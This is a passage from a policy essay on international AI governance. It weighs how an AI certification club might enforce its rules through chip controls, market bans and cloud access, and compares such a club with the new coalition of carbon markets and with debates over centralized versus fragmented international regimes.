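An AI club could use Nordhaus's general tariff, but governments would probably look first at penalties connected with AI itself. The obvious one is to keep AI from uncertified countries off members' markets. Banning the sale of a chatbot is fairly simple, but the certification plan would ban every product made with uncertified AI. That would be much harder to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell which model was used to design a car.

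A ban limited to AI products also hurts only developers that sell abroad. OpenAI could lose a large European business, but a Chinese developer that gives its models away would lose little. Nordhaus has a similar objection to tariffs based on the carbon in imported goods. The United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so such a tariff would put almost no pressure on its coal-fired power stations.

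Members could also withhold chips. They would have to promise not to sell what another member had refused to sell, a rule that existing export-control groups call "no undercut". This penalty is easier to enforce than a ban on software because chips are physical objects and few companies make the best ones, though smuggling has weakened it in China's case. It is also expensive for members because they lose revenue from chip sales, whereas countries that impose a small tariff in Nordhaus's model gain from it.

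Cutting off access to cloud services may be the quickest penalty to apply. A licensed data-centre operator could block a foreign developer within hours and restore its access when the developer's country complied. Members would first need rules on identifying customers, because a developer could otherwise rent chips through a company in a certified country.

American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a club that includes the United States could put heavy pressure on most outsiders. A club without the United States would rely mainly on access to its members' markets for leverage. Such a club would therefore have the least leverage over the United States, the country whose participation it needed most.

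### A coalition of carbon markets

Governments with carbon markets have created a multilateral group that leaves their existing systems in place. Brazil proposed the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets at the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025. (Companies are legally required to take part in "compliance" markets.) Marques reported for the conference presidency that eleven governments, counting the EU as one, endorsed it on 7 November. According to ICAP, 17 countries and the EU had endorsed it by 15 November.

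The coalition formally started in Florence in May 2026, with Brazil as chair and China and the EU as co-chairs. In September its members met in Wuhan and adopted a work plan for 2026–2030 and rules for a secretariat, according to the World Resources Institute's *WRI Calls For Greater Developing Country Participation in Global Carbon Market Coalition* (2026). They adopted another declaration on 16 November at this year's climate conference in Antalya, where Indonesia and South Korea joined the coalition.

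This brought the coalition to 13 members and 34 observers, according to Zhang and Wang (2026) in *碳排放权交易市场开放联盟通过《COP31宣言》*. For its first two years the secretariat will work online, with China leading on technical guidance, Brazil on administration and the EU on external relations. Working groups will cover market design, how to measure and check emissions, and the use of offset credits.

The website of the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets lists Brazil, China, the EU, Canada, France, Germany, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Kingdom as the other members. Chile, Mexico, Armenia and Zambia endorsed the idea on the first day but are not members. The World Resources Institute, an observer, has asked the coalition to bring in more developing countries and to test solutions in voluntary pilot projects.

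China and the EU have the two largest carbon markets, which are not linked, so their joint leadership of the coalition is an achievement. But the coalition doesn't require them to accept each other's allowances or to tighten their caps. Under its founding declaration, the coalition will "explore options to promote interoperability" in the long term, according to the Salata Institute's *Harvard-MIT research shapes COP30 initiative on carbon market integration*. In its first year, the coalition has mostly worked on its own organization.

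The carbon pricing coalition had many existing systems to bring together. Carbon pricing covered 28 percent of global emissions in 2025, up from 24 percent a year earlier, according to the European Commission's *How EU climate diplomacy is driving carbon pricing around the world*. Few governments have anything like an AI licence, so an AI coalition would have less to connect. It could still begin by agreeing on measurement, such as whether to count synthetic data towards training compute and what makes an incident serious enough to report. The international network of AI safety institutes does related work on testing, but China was not among its founders.

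### One central body or several

Certification would give an international organization much more power than the carbon-market coalition has. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines the history of other international regimes to see when such power helps.

A central body can make governments take its rules seriously. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Poorer countries and campaign groups also find it cheaper to attend one forum than a dozen. A single body is also less likely to produce contradictory rules. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of some greenhouse gases to protect the ozone layer. Its Kigali Amendment now phases down the same gases, but governments took almost thirty years to resolve the contradiction.

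Large negotiations, however, are slow. In 1947, 19 countries agreed in 8 months to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 countries needed 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut, although they were also negotiating many other issues. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, and it can block better ideas even if it is ineffective. It may also have to weaken its rules to attract important members. Negotiators left most legal obligations out of the Paris climate agreement so that the US president could join without the Senate's consent.

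Having several forums can help or hurt. Campaigners against landmines gave up on a slow UN process and got a treaty elsewhere. But powerful states can move an issue to whichever forum suits them, as rich countries did when they took intellectual property to the WTO over the protests of developing countries.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be valuable, but a bad one would be worse than many separate ones. They suggest expiry dates and regular renegotiation to keep a body from becoming outdated. A common minimum standard somewhat reduces the risk of relying on one body, because national regulators would keep working if it failed. But the standard itself could become outdated. If it used a compute threshold, for example, improved training methods could allow dangerous models to fall below the threshold before a slow central body revised it.

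### Whether links help or hinder a later agreement

Advocates of links expect them to build support for a broader agreement. Companies that profit from a link want to keep and extend it, and officials learn to work together. Green, Sterner and Wagner think these groups could push for stronger global action. Trade policy offers some evidence. Cihon and colleagues describe how bilateral, regional and sectoral trade treaties combined with a general tariff agreement to form the WTO. But that took decades, a very long time in AI.

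Theory gives less reason for optimism. Nordhaus found that ten identical countries left to form climate coalitions would settle into five pairs and stay that way. Larger coalitions require more of each member, and members are more tempted to leave them. A link between Britain and Canada would therefore not necessarily lead to one with Japan, let alone with China.

Critics have the opposite worry, that links make governments comfortable enough to stop negotiating. To estimate how strong this effect might be, suppose each unit of precaution gives each of the ten countries a benefit of 1, and each further unit costs the country that takes it 1 more than the last. Acting alone, each country takes 1 unit and has a net gain of 9.5. In pairs, each takes 2 units and gains 18. With full cooperation, each takes 10 and gains 50. Pairing up reduces each country's further gain from a global agreement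 from 40.5 to 32, so about four fifths of the incentive to negotiate remains.

The motive may be weaker than this arithmetic suggests, because voters may not distinguish a small agreement from a large one. Cihon and colleagues note that governments sometimes move an issue to a forum with no real power to placate people at home. They also cite some researchers who think one such forum, the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on climate, helped because it obtained voluntary commitments from countries that Kyoto did not bind. In carbon markets, links don't seem to have discouraged governments from wider cooperation. The EU has more links than anyone else and co-chairs the new coalition, though the coalition has required very little of the EU so far.

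The danger of incompatible blocs looks more serious. Early design choices tend to last because groups that benefit from a link resist changes to its terms. A later British link with California, for example, would presumably have to fit the EU carbon rules that Britain has agreed to follow.

AI links could divide the world more sharply because allies will probably make the first ones. If Britain and Canada built a shared safety test on the reports they plan to exchange through Five Eyes, China could not check the test or be expected to adopt it. The two governments could reduce this problem by publishing the definitions and scoring rules, while keeping the test questions secret, and by letting any country that met those rules apply to join.

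Governments can still agree on such basics before they link their rules. Hardly anyone yet has a financial interest in a particular way of counting compute or deadline for reporting incidents. Once regulators have built their systems and companies have paid to comply, every change will have opponents.
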